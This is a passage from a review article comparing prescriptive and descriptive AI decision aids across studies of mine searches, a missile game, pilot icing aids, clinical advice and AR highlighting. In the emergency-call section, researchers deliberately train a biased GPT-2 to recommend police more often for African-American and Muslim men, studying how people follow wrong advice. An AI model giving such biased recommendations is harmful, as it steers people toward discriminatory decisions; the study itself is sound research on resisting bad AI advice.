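Only the first half of this advice has direct support. The drones gave good advice, and players who followed it more closely found more treasure, with a correlation of 0.77, so anything that made players obey would look helpful. Luebbers acknowledges that the same persuasive explanations would probably have made players do worse if the drones had given poor advice. The study did not test whether showing players the chances would have protected them.

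The group has also tried larger grids. The thesis simulated 300-second searches with one robot and one simulated person. MARS found every mine in an area of 717 squares, but in larger areas it could not compute new advice quickly enough, and it found only 36% of the mines in 1,527 squares and none in 5,949. A version that plans first over regions and then over individual squares found 94% and 37% in those two areas. The simulated person always obeyed, so these results reflect the quality of the planning, not the choice of display.

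Luebbers describes a further experiment but reports no results from it. It would compare recommendations alone with recommendations plus either a detailed or a regional heatmap, so no group would have only a heatmap. In 2024, Tabrez and colleagues outlined another plan, in which pairs of people would defuse mines together. The heatmap would switch between partners, on the theory that whoever has it will tend to lead while the one with only arrows rests.

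### Six displays in a missile game

The six sets of symbols that Daronnat and colleagues tested differ in content as well as form. The content is based on Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, a framework that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Level 1 covers what an AI agent is doing, level 2 why, and level 3 what it will do next. A robot in the four-room search might report that it is scanning room C (level 1) because its last reading was unclear (level 2), and that it will scan room D next (level 3).

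The levels resemble the parts of situation awareness, but they mainly concern the agent. Someone could know what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next, and still know little about the building. The levels also don't depend on whether a display recommends anything, so the researchers could pair each level with one descriptive and one prescriptive display.

The 180 participants, aged 18 to 34, each saw one of the six displays, with 30 people per display. They had to shoot down missiles heading for cities and ignore the 30% that would land elsewhere, while moving clouds hid part of the screen. Three missiles appeared every five seconds in the easy level, which lasted two minutes (72 missiles), and every four seconds in the hard level, which lasted another two (90 missiles). An aiming agent could move the crosshair for them, but 20% of its decisions were wrong, and players could take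 over at any time. Everyone played without help, with the agent alone, with the symbols alone, and with both.

The table shows how players' scores changed when they had the symbols alone, compared with no help. Recall is the share of threatening missiles that players hit, precision is the share of their hits that were on threatening missiles, and F1 combines the two. All three run from 0 to 1. The last column gives trust as a score, not a change.

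| Display | Level | Researchers' label | Recall | Precision | F1 | Trust (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat Shapes | 1 | Prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| Priority Numbers | 1 | Descriptive | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 3.72 |
| Agent's Prioritisation | 2 | Prescriptive | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| Missile Paths | 2 | Descriptive | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 | 4.75 |
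| Agent's Plan | 3 | Prescriptive | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 4.05 |
| Performance Graph | 3 | Descriptive | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 4.30 |

Priority Numbers improved precision significantly more than any of the three prescriptive displays. Missile Paths beat two of them, Threat Shapes and Agent's Plan. Agent's Prioritisation, which drew larger squares on more important threats, produced the biggest gain in recall. Agent's Plan made players miss more threats, perhaps because it drew lines across an already busy screen to show the plan of an agent that was not doing the aiming. Players did better with the aiming agent, whether or not they also had symbols.

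Daronnat and colleagues conclude that descriptive displays helped more, because people who made their own decisions came to understand the task better. They state the opposite in one sentence of the discussion, but favour descriptive displays in both the abstract and the conclusion. Averaging the F1 column by label gives a gain of 0.03 for descriptive displays and a loss of 0.03 for prescriptive ones. They compare pairs of displays but do not report a test of the three descriptive displays against the three prescriptive ones.

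The averages also depend on the labels, which are doubtful for Priority Numbers and Threat Shapes. If a display instead counts as prescriptive when it shows an order of targets, Priority Numbers joins Agent's Prioritisation and Agent's Plan in the prescriptive group, and Threat Shapes joins Missile Paths and Performance Graph in the descriptive group. The average change in F1 is then about +0.003 for both groups. Because relabelling two displays removes the general advantage, the evidence for it is not very convincing. The differences between individual displays are much better supported.

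The researchers measured reliance by how long players steered the crosshair themselves, so less steering meant more reliance on the aiming agent. When players had both the agent and the symbols, those with Agent's Plan relied on the agent significantly more than those with Threat Shapes, Missile Paths or Agent's Prioritisation. Seeing where the agent was heading may have made players more willing to let it continue. But steering time doesn't show whether players took over at the right moments, which matters because the agent was wrong a fifth of the time.

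Trust ratings did not split simply between descriptive and prescriptive displays either. Without the aiming agent, players gave higher trust ratings at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1. With the agent, the Threat Shapes group reported significantly less trust than the Agent's Plan group in the test results, but the opposite appears in the discussion. Trust was measured with a single question about whether players could trust "the agent", and the answers are hard to interpret for a session where the only help was a set of symbols.

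Players' ratings of their workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the displays, with or without the aiming agent. The paper's conclusion states that descriptive displays increased cognitive load, but the tests don't support this. A fast game may be tiring whatever symbols are on the screen. The measures may also have failed to detect a difference, especially in situation awareness, which players rated for themselves after each session.

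A more direct method is to pause the task and ask people what is happening. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 30 people in a mock search-and-rescue task with a four-legged robot. Half used an augmented-reality headset and half used a phone, and both devices showed the same information, including a recommended route. The headset made people better at noticing basic facts about the robot, but not at understanding or predicting what it was doing. It also did not improve any level of their awareness of the surroundings. Eye tracking showed that people with the headset looked less at the map and more at the virtual graphics, but not more at the room.

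This is somewhat relevant to the mine search, which projected both of its displays onto the floor. That paper's title refers to shared situational awareness, but the experiment measured trust, interpretability, load, time and compliance. A heatmap in a headset might well give people a better picture of where the mines are while making them less likely to notice a real obstacle in front of them, but neither study can show whether it does.

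### Comparing the results

The mine search is the better controlled comparison, because the arrows and the heatmap came from the same probabilities and the same person used both. In the missile game, every display contained different information. Missile Paths may have helped because it was descriptive, because trajectories are useful for deciding what to shoot, or because its lines were easy to read. We can't separate these explanations, because the game had only one display for each combination of form and level.

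Neither study found that descriptive displays were significantly more tiring, even though that is the usual argument against them. People in the mine search did take longer with descriptive displays, at least compared with a simple arrow. The missile game didn't measure how long each decision took, and the missiles kept coming whether or not the player was ready. Some of its prescriptive displays still left players a lot to interpret, such as the relative size and opacity of several squares. The mine search's arrow to the next square is much easier to follow, which may partly explain why the two studies give different impressions of prescriptive displays.

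Both tasks also left out much of what could make a descriptive display worthwhile. In the mine search, players had almost no information of their own, because whatever they found by opening boxes went straight into the shared map. They received nothing like the radio message about room A. Missile players could watch the missiles move and sometimes spot the agent's mistakes, but they had no expertise or background knowledge to add. A doctor who has examined the patient, or a firefighter who knows the building, has much more to combine with a heatmap.

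The stakes were also low, and the sessions were short. Nobody used a display for weeks, so the results don't show whether people stop checking arrows that are usually right or get quicker at reading heatmaps. The AI in both games made mistakes, but neither experiment varied how often it was wrong to see which display helped people handle the errors better. An experiment on emergency calls, which compared recommendations with flags, addressed that problem more directly.

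Newer systems make the comparison harder by combining displays with automatic help. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which eight people told a robot where to stack objects. In one condition, they saw a heatmap of how stable each position would be, and the system automatically moved their chosen position to a better one. In the other, they had neither. They succeeded in 19 of 24 trials with both and 17 of 24 with neither, and six of the eight preferred having the help.

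Two extra successes are too few to show much, and the snapping could account for both. One participant preferred the guided version despite succeeding less often with it. The study would need a group that saw the heatmap without the snapping to isolate the heatmap's effect. Adding a third group that saw only a recommended position would allow a comparison of descriptive and prescriptive displays.

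## What happens when the AI is wrong?

Pilots in a flight simulator did worse with an inaccurate decision aid than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid told them what to do than when it described the problem. In an experiment with emergency calls, a biased AI skewed people's decisions when it made recommendations, but not when it showed descriptive flags. Non-experts largely ignored an unbiased AI's flags too, so this result doesn't show that descriptive displays help people spot errors.

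### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift on the iced surface. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to detect ice by its effect on how the aircraft flies. The project's human factors researchers also tested how to present this information to pilots, using 27 commercial pilots in three groups of nine. One group had a status display showing where the ice was, another had a command display showing how to respond, and the third had no aid.

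Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and nowhere in four. The aids were right 70% of the time. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% when the aid was right and 89% when it was wrong. The last two figures combine the status and command displays.

If those rates apply to all the approaches, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to stalls in about 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid.

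Inaccurate information was probably so harmful because the two kinds of stall need roughly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but a tailplane stall pushes the nose down and the pilot has to pull it up. Pilots also can't easily check where the ice is. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots for the same project, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots can't always see the tailplane.

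When the displays were wrong, pilots using either one performed worse than the unaided pilots, but the command display did more harm. Wrong information also hurt performance more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The status display may have done so much harm because it left little to interpret. A pilot who knows the response to each kind of icing needs only one more step to act on "ice on the tailplane". A display with probabilities for both locations would have left more room for doubt, but the experiment didn't include one.

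Bragg and colleagues suggest command displays for urgent problems, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays when a wrong action would be very serious or there is more time. A stall during an approach is urgent, and a wrong action would be very serious, so this advice supports both kinds of display. The researchers also argued that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That seems too strong, because no aid is perfect and the experiment tested only one that was wrong 30% of the time. A command display may do better once the aid is reliable enough, as the arrow did in the invented comparison with the map.

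A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared more automated systems with less automated ones, including the icing experiment. More automation correlated with better performance while the system worked (average rank correlation 0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Six of the experiments compared a system that only analysed information with one that also selected an action, which is roughly the difference between descriptive and prescriptive displays. In those six, the correlations were much stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90.

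The −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. It also measures how people cope without the system, not how they respond to wrong advice. People usually know when an aid has stopped working, but they can't tell a wrong arrow from a right one by its appearance. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces.

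### Recommendations and flags in emergency calls

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested wrong advice on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each person read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line about men having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether each man was white or African-American and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

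One group in each population had no AI, and the others had advice from a version of GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. The researchers had trained one version, using only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often regardless of race or religion.

The prescriptive advice read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the descriptive advice read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model didn't suggest calling the police, the prescriptive version recommended medical help and the descriptive version showed no flag. The experiment varied only the wording, so it didn't test arrows, heatmaps or other graphics.

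The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no effect. If someone would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, a ratio of 1.5 raises this to about 39% and a ratio of 2.8 to about 55%. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Effect on calling the police | No AI | Recommendation, unbiased AI | Recommendation, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
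| Clinicians: man is African-American | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: man is Muslim | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: man is African-American | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: man is Muslim | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Clinicians: AI suggests police | – | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
| Non-experts: AI suggests police | – | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

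Without AI, neither population showed a significant bias. Adam and colleagues warn that this may be because the summaries stated race and religion outright, and that a name, voice or photograph might have brought out more prejudice. With the biased recommendations, both populations became more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, and clinical training did little to prevent this. With biased flags instead, there were no significant disparities.

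But when a result is significant in one group and not in another, the difference between the groups may not itself be significant. A rough test using the published confidence intervals suggests that flags reduced the religious disparity compared with recommendations, with p-values of about 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts. The evidence is weaker for the racial disparity, with p-values of about 0.25 and 0.07. The evidence that people followed the biased AI's recommendations more than its flags is much stronger.

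The two wordings also differed in how often people saw advice. The recommendation groups received an instruction on every call, including explicit advice to send medical help, while the flag groups saw nothing when the model classified a call as safe. The adherence ratios compare calls where the AI suggested the police with calls where it didn't, so the explicit medical advice could have widened the gap between the wordings. A fairer test would show the flag groups a message such as "our model found no sign of violence" on calls classified as safe.

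GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, but the difference matters less here because respondents saw only one line of output. The experiment tested how people react to wrong advice, and they would have seen the same line if a stronger model had given that advice. However, a current model could add a fluent argument for its recommendation, which might make the recommendation harder to reject.

### Better judgement or weaker influence?

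Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough leeway to correct for the model's shortcomings. The clinicians' results fit this conclusion, since they followed the unbiased flags (1.57) and not the biased ones (0.87). But non-experts largely ignored the flags whether the AI was unbiased (1.18) or biased (0.99), which doesn't support it. Even clinicians were influenced less by the unbiased AI's flags (1.57) than by its recommendations (2.74).

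Clinicians may not have been able to tell the two models apart, since the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 has a p-value of about 0.05 by the same rough test. The difference between clinicians and non-experts in their use of unbiased flags could easily be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.3.

Adam and colleagues offer a possible reason for the clinicians' behaviour. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and clinicians may have found this excessive. If so, they noticed how often the model suggested the police, but not necessarily for whom. They might not have noticed the bias in a model that suggested the police at the usual rate but for the wrong men.

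People need to be able to follow good advice and reject bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of this ability and distinguishes it from agreeing with an AI often. A display can reduce how much bad advice people accept by helping them recognise it or by making them less willing to accept any advice.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 decisions with two options each, and is right on 80 of them. With recommendations, people accept 90% of the good advice and 70% of the bad. Now suppose a flag cuts their acceptance of bad advice to 50%:

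| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 | 0.76 |
| Flag that only weakens influence | 62 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 72 | 0.76 |
| Flag that improves judgement | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 | 1.28 |

Both flags prevent the same number of mistakes when the AI is wrong, but the one that only weakens the AI's influence leads to more mistakes overall. The last column shows sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell good advice from bad. Sensitivity is z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted), where z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. For the recommendation, this is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. A separate measure, bias, captures people's general tendency to accept advice.

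Reducing the AI's influence on people can still be useful if the AI is poor. If the AI in the example were right only half the time, the three rows would give about 60, 64 and 70 correct decisions. Ignoring a heavily biased model is also better than following it. But in such cases, removing the AI may be better than making its output easier to ignore.

The emergency-call experiment can't show which effect occurred, because the published analysis measures disparity and adherence but doesn't score each decision as right or wrong. A better test would use calls with known outcomes and give both groups the same AI advice, some of it wrong. Researchers could then measure how often people accepted good and bad advice with each wording. They would also need a group without AI to see how many cases people get right on their own.

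*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions, both with and without recommendations. Different groups saw different amounts of extra information, and neither the recommendations nor the information was always accurate. People were better at telling accurate information from inaccurate information when they had no recommendations. But they chose the right vehicle more often with recommendations, and the extra information significantly improved their choices only when recommendations came with it.

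This supports part of the case for descriptive displays, because people do seem to examine information more closely when nobody has told them what to choose. But they still have to use that information to make a better choice, and in this task recommendations helped more. Descriptive displays might compare better if the AI were wrong more often.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a similar task in which everyone saw recommendations. The 131 students each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, they also saw how the aid had scored each vehicle, including which weather and other conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had missed a condition, the symbol for that condition was absent from a graph.

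Students were better at telling good advice from bad when they had this information, but the improvement came from accepting more good advice. They didn't reject significantly more bad advice, even though the screen showed evidence of the aid's mistakes. Adding descriptive information to a recommendation can therefore improve decisions without giving much protection when the AI is wrong.

### Medical advice and reasoning puzzles

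Few medical studies have compared prescriptive and descriptive advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Only two examined how the AI communicated its advice. One, which appears to be the emergency-call experiment, found that clinicians agreed more with prescriptive than with descriptive advice. The other found that more assertive advice improved some of the clinicians' attitudes towards the AI. Neither result shows which style leads to better medical decisions.

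Thirteen of the review's 45 studies reported separate results for correct and incorrect advice, and incorrect advice often made diagnoses worse. Clinicians trusted incorrect advice less than correct advice and followed it less often. In two studies, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and most tested diagnosis, so the results may not apply to a busy ward.

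Explanations did not reliably help. Of the thirteen studies that measured their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Some of these explanations were highlights on images, which can also mislead in other ways (see the next section).

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support on two reasoning tasks. In one, 100 people worked out the missing panel in grids of shapes. In the other, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Each support group had 20 people and saw the AI's answer. Some also saw an explanation, or the AI's probability for every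 possible answer.

The table shows results for the written explanations and probabilities, and for the law test it also includes the answer alone as a comparison. To correct an AI error, people had to reject the AI's answer and then choose the right one.

| Task and support | Correct AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes: answer and AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
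| Shapes: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law test: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law test: answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law test: answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law test: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the law test, people with AI explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group. They accepted more correct answers and corrected more errors, which suggests they judged the advice better and didn't just become more or less willing to accept it, possibly because people can check a written argument against the wording of the question. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

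On the shape puzzles, people shown AI explanations corrected the AI's errors least often and people shown probabilities corrected them most often, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The groups also saw answers from different AI systems. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied the explanations and a specialised neural network supplied the probabilities, so the errors some groups saw may have been easier to spot.

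Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best support depends on the task. The law test gives good evidence that AI explanations can help with verbal reasoning. There is only weak evidence that probabilities are better for visual puzzles. The paper also probably contains a reporting mistake, since it gives identical test results for error correction and overall accuracy on the law test. The significant differences in accuracy are clearer because the paper also compares the groups in pairs.

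Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60% on either task. On the law test, people who saw only the AI's answer scored well below that because they rejected more than a third of its correct answers. The invented comparison of the arrow and the map left out this kind of error. None of the groups saw probabilities without a recommended answer, so the study compares additions to a prescriptive display and doesn't test a purely descriptive one.

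In another study by the same group, 27 people solved shape puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. People may say that an explanation has helped them decide even when it hasn't improved their decision.

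### Does showing the AI's confidence help?

Adding the AI's confidence to a prescriptive display seems to be only a partial fix. In the four-room search, an arrow labelled "40%" would give the person a reason to doubt the advice, but wouldn't help them choose another room.

Some evidence suggests that such labels help pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), a follow-up to the icing experiment, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only how reliable the icing aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its current confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls, judged the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

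The newer experiment with uncrewed vehicles found no such benefit. Half the students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. When confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. Their ability to tell good advice from bad didn't differ significantly between the two levels, and students with confidence labels did no better overall than those without. The labels changed how willing people were to accept advice, as weaker wording may have done in the emergency calls.

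*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* gives a good explanation for the different results. In the pilots' experiment, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Some pilots said they did the opposite of low-confidence advice. If there were two options and both confidence levels were equally common, always following the aid would give 57% correct decisions, while reversing its low-confidence advice would give 82%.

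The same strategy would have hurt the students. Their aid's low-confidence advice was still right 60% of the time, so reversing it would give only 65% correct decisions, compared with 75% for always following the aid. To benefit from the labels, the students had to use them as a cue to check more carefully and then find the errors, whereas the pilots could benefit without finding any. The pilots' success is therefore weak evidence about aids whose low-confidence advice is usually right, and even their strategy meant rejecting some good advice.

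High confidence brings a different problem because it can encourage automation bias when people are least likely to look for a mistake. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* reports an experiment on diagnosing computer network faults in which people were more likely to accept an automated diagnosis, including a wrong one, when the system showed more confidence. They also looked at less of the available evidence. In one of the two medical studies of confidence reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI showed high certainty.

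Even an accurate confidence figure may not help if the same cases are hard for both people and the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases. To benefit from a confidence figure, people need other information about those cases, such as a second test, a colleague's opinion or the radio message about room A.

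Confidence figures also need to match how often the AI is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so a model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time. People can learn to correct for this. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. They improved with practice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant it was more likely to be wrong.

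But those participants learned immediately after each judgement whether they were correct, and had no other tasks. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and the AI may have changed by then. Without quick feedback, it seems safer to check the AI's calibration before deploying it than to expect users to work it out.

Specific evidence may be more useful than a general warning. In a question-answering game, *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%. People can check such evidence, whereas a confidence score only shows how much checking might be worthwhile.

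The AI's confidence can also determine who decides. Cohen and colleagues calculated from the shape-puzzle results that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI had decided whenever its top answer was much more probable than the next one, and left the rest to the person. People who saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves were 60.5% accurate. The researchers devised this rule afterwards and tested it on the same answers, so it needs a new trial. It would also leave nobody to catch the AI's mistakes when it was confident.

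## Can highlighting mislead even when it gives no advice?

Highlighting can mislead even when it gives no advice, because it draws attention to whatever the system has selected and people can miss important things that are unmarked. It works best when people can check each marked item quickly and missing some unmarked ones would do little harm.

### Choosing what to mark

Every highlight follows a rule about what to mark, and the best rule depends on the purpose. *Guided Data Discovery in Interactive Visualizations via Active Search* (Monadjemi, Chai and colleagues, 2020) compared three rules on 50,000 short social media posts from a fictional city, of which 1.3% mentioned an illness. A program started with one relevant post and picked 250 more, learning after each pick whether the post was relevant. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

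| Rule for picking the next post | Relevant posts found | Different symptoms found | Quality of the trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 3 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Most likely to be relevant | 196 | 20 | 0.82 |
| Most uncertain | 64 | 18 | 0.84 |

The last column is the chance that the classifier scores a random relevant post above a random irrelevant one. Picking the posts most likely to be relevant found three times as many relevant posts as picking the most uncertain ones, but trained a slightly worse classifier. Someone looking for patients would therefore want the likely posts, while someone improving the classifier would want the uncertain ones. If a map showed either set as orange dots, a viewer who didn't know how the posts were picked could assume that an uncertain post came from someone who was probably ill.

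A missing mark is ambiguous too. In the four-room search, an unmarked room D might have a low chance of holding the casualty, or the robot might never have scanned it.

### What people miss

*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard model of search to explain how a cue helps. A person inspects objects one at a time until they find the target. If there are n objects and each takes time T to inspect, the search takes a + nT/2 on average, where a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue cuts this to a + T, because the person inspects only one object.

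The model also implies that even a perfectly accurate cue can make people less likely to notice other important things. In a room with 48 objects, a person without a cue inspects about 24 before finding the target. Suppose one of the other objects is a gas leak that nobody has mentioned. Someone searching in random order has an even chance of finding it before the target, while someone who goes straight to the cued object has almost no chance.

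In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) tested this with 16 military personnel who piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. Cues marked some of the targets and were correct either 100% or 75% of the time. The cues helped participants find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. Yeh's (2000) doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, adds that when the cues were only partly reliable, participants detected more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object. They seem to have looked around more when they couldn't count on the cue.

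A small surgical experiment found a similar pattern with displays that made no recommendations. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that the experimenters gave some participants image guidance and then checked who had noticed an unexpected surgical clip. One kind of guidance showed three views of the brain on a separate screen. The others used augmented reality to overlay the anatomy as a solid shape, a wire mesh or partly transparent contours.

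| Guidance | Noticed the clip |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| Solid overlay | 2 of 10 |
| Wire mesh overlay | 4 of 10 |
| Partly transparent overlay | 4 of 10 |

All four kinds of guidance made people faster and more precise at the main task. Only 14 of the 40 people with guidance noticed the clip, and a rough test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.003. The groups are too small to show which kind of guidance is worst, and the original paper doesn't explain how people were judged to have noticed the clip. The overlays probably weren't just hiding the clip, given the result for the separate screen, which covered nothing in the scene.

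The effect doesn't always appear. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments, one on a desktop screen, one in an augmented-reality headset and one in virtual reality. People looked for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a rarer, higher-priority target, which never was. In all three experiments, people made more errors on the priority target when the routine one was cued, but the difference wasn't significant even in the combined data (p = 0.14). The confidence interval runs from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more. That range includes increases that would matter in a hospital or a cockpit, but it is hard to reconcile with an increase as large as the one in the surgical experiment. Warden's participants were looking for the priority target, which may have made it harder to overlook than the unexpected clip in the surgical experiment.

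### When the mark is in the wrong place

Marks can also point to the wrong thing. In the 2023 experiment by Warden and colleagues, 56 students wore a headset and searched a room for one of 48 objects built from toy blocks. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds and then searched without help or with one of three cues:

- An arrow pointed towards the target and became a circle once the person was looking at it.
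- A minimap showed the room from above, with a yellow box around the target.
- An icon kept the picture of the target in view, without showing where it was.

For half the students, the location cues were wrong in 17% of searches. In those searches, the target was missing and the arrow or yellow box indicated a similar object instead. The correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present".

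Students chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right, about 65% of the time when there was no cue, and only 13% of the time when the arrow was wrong. The minimap results were almost identical. The minimap's yellow box on a plan of the room named no action, but it marked the supposed target, so students only had to select it.

Accuracy with the icon fell from 80% to 43%. (The paper also gives 57% in one place, but its stated error rate of about 60% fits the lower figure.) Warden and colleagues suggest that the icon encouraged students to compare objects carefully, since they could check every detail against the picture. That is plausible, but comparing the icon with the arrow and the box isn't quite fair, because in the "wrong" searches the arrow and the box gave false information, while the icon still showed the true target, which wasn't in the room.

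Students who accepted the object that the arrow wrongly indicated took 11 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected it took 41, probably because they had to search much of the room to convince themselves that the target was missing. A wrong highlight can therefore mislead even people who doubt it, if they don't have time to look elsewhere.

### An agent that highlighted clues

Searching for an object is simpler than working out what a set of clues means. In *Addressing attentional issues in augmented reality with adaptive agents*, Syiem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people to solve a fictional murder from 60 short notes, about half of them irrelevant. Participants had to name the murderer, weapon, time, place and motive. Twenty had paper notes, 20 had virtual notes in an augmented-reality headset, and 20 had the same virtual notes with help from an AI agent.

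The agent didn't know the solution and recommended no answers. It tracked which notes people looked at and which they placed on virtual boards, and it changed the notes in three ways:

- **Clustering:** It coloured loose notes to match the board whose contents they most resembled.
- **Outlining:** It drew an outline around notes that seemed relevant to what the person was doing.
- **Folding:** It shrank notes that seemed irrelevant to a one-word heading, which the person could open again.

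Even the headings involved a choice, because the software labelled each note with its first grammatical subject. It gave "Miss Smith often followed Mr Kelley" the heading "Smith", so someone gathering evidence about Kelley could reasonably skip that note, although it might be what they needed.

The table shows how many correct answers people gave per minute.

| Condition | Average | Standard deviation |
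| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Virtual notes | 0.138 | 0.060 |
| Virtual notes with the agent | 0.142 | 0.113 |

The averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), but results varied almost twice as much with the agent as in the other groups. Syiem and colleagues compared the five best and five worst performers in the agent group. Four of the best used the agent to filter, group and find notes, while four of the worst kept undoing its folding. Syiem and colleagues conclude that people who were more receptive to the agent benefited more from it.

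That conclusion needs some caution. One person scored 0.487, more than three times the group's average. Without that person, the standard deviation would fall from 0.113 to about 0.081, much closer to those of the other two groups. People may also have found the agent easier to use because they were solving the case quickly, rather than the other way round.

Syiem and colleagues give three reasons why some people didn't take up the agent's help:

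- **Preferences:** Eight of the 20 opened every folded note because they wanted to see the full text. Eight said clustering helped them find related notes, but only two said the same of outlining.
- **Trust:** Some people stopped trusting the agent after it did something they didn't understand, which happened most often near the start, when it had little to go on.
- **Knowledge of what the agent could do:** Some expected it to know which clues mattered to the murder, although the researchers had told them that it only followed their own behaviour.

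The third reason explains some of the agent's strangest behaviour. People who began by clearing away irrelevant notes spent their time looking at them, so the agent outlined those notes and folded the useful ones. A person who understood this could still use the pattern, but to anyone else the outlines looked like bad advice about the murder.

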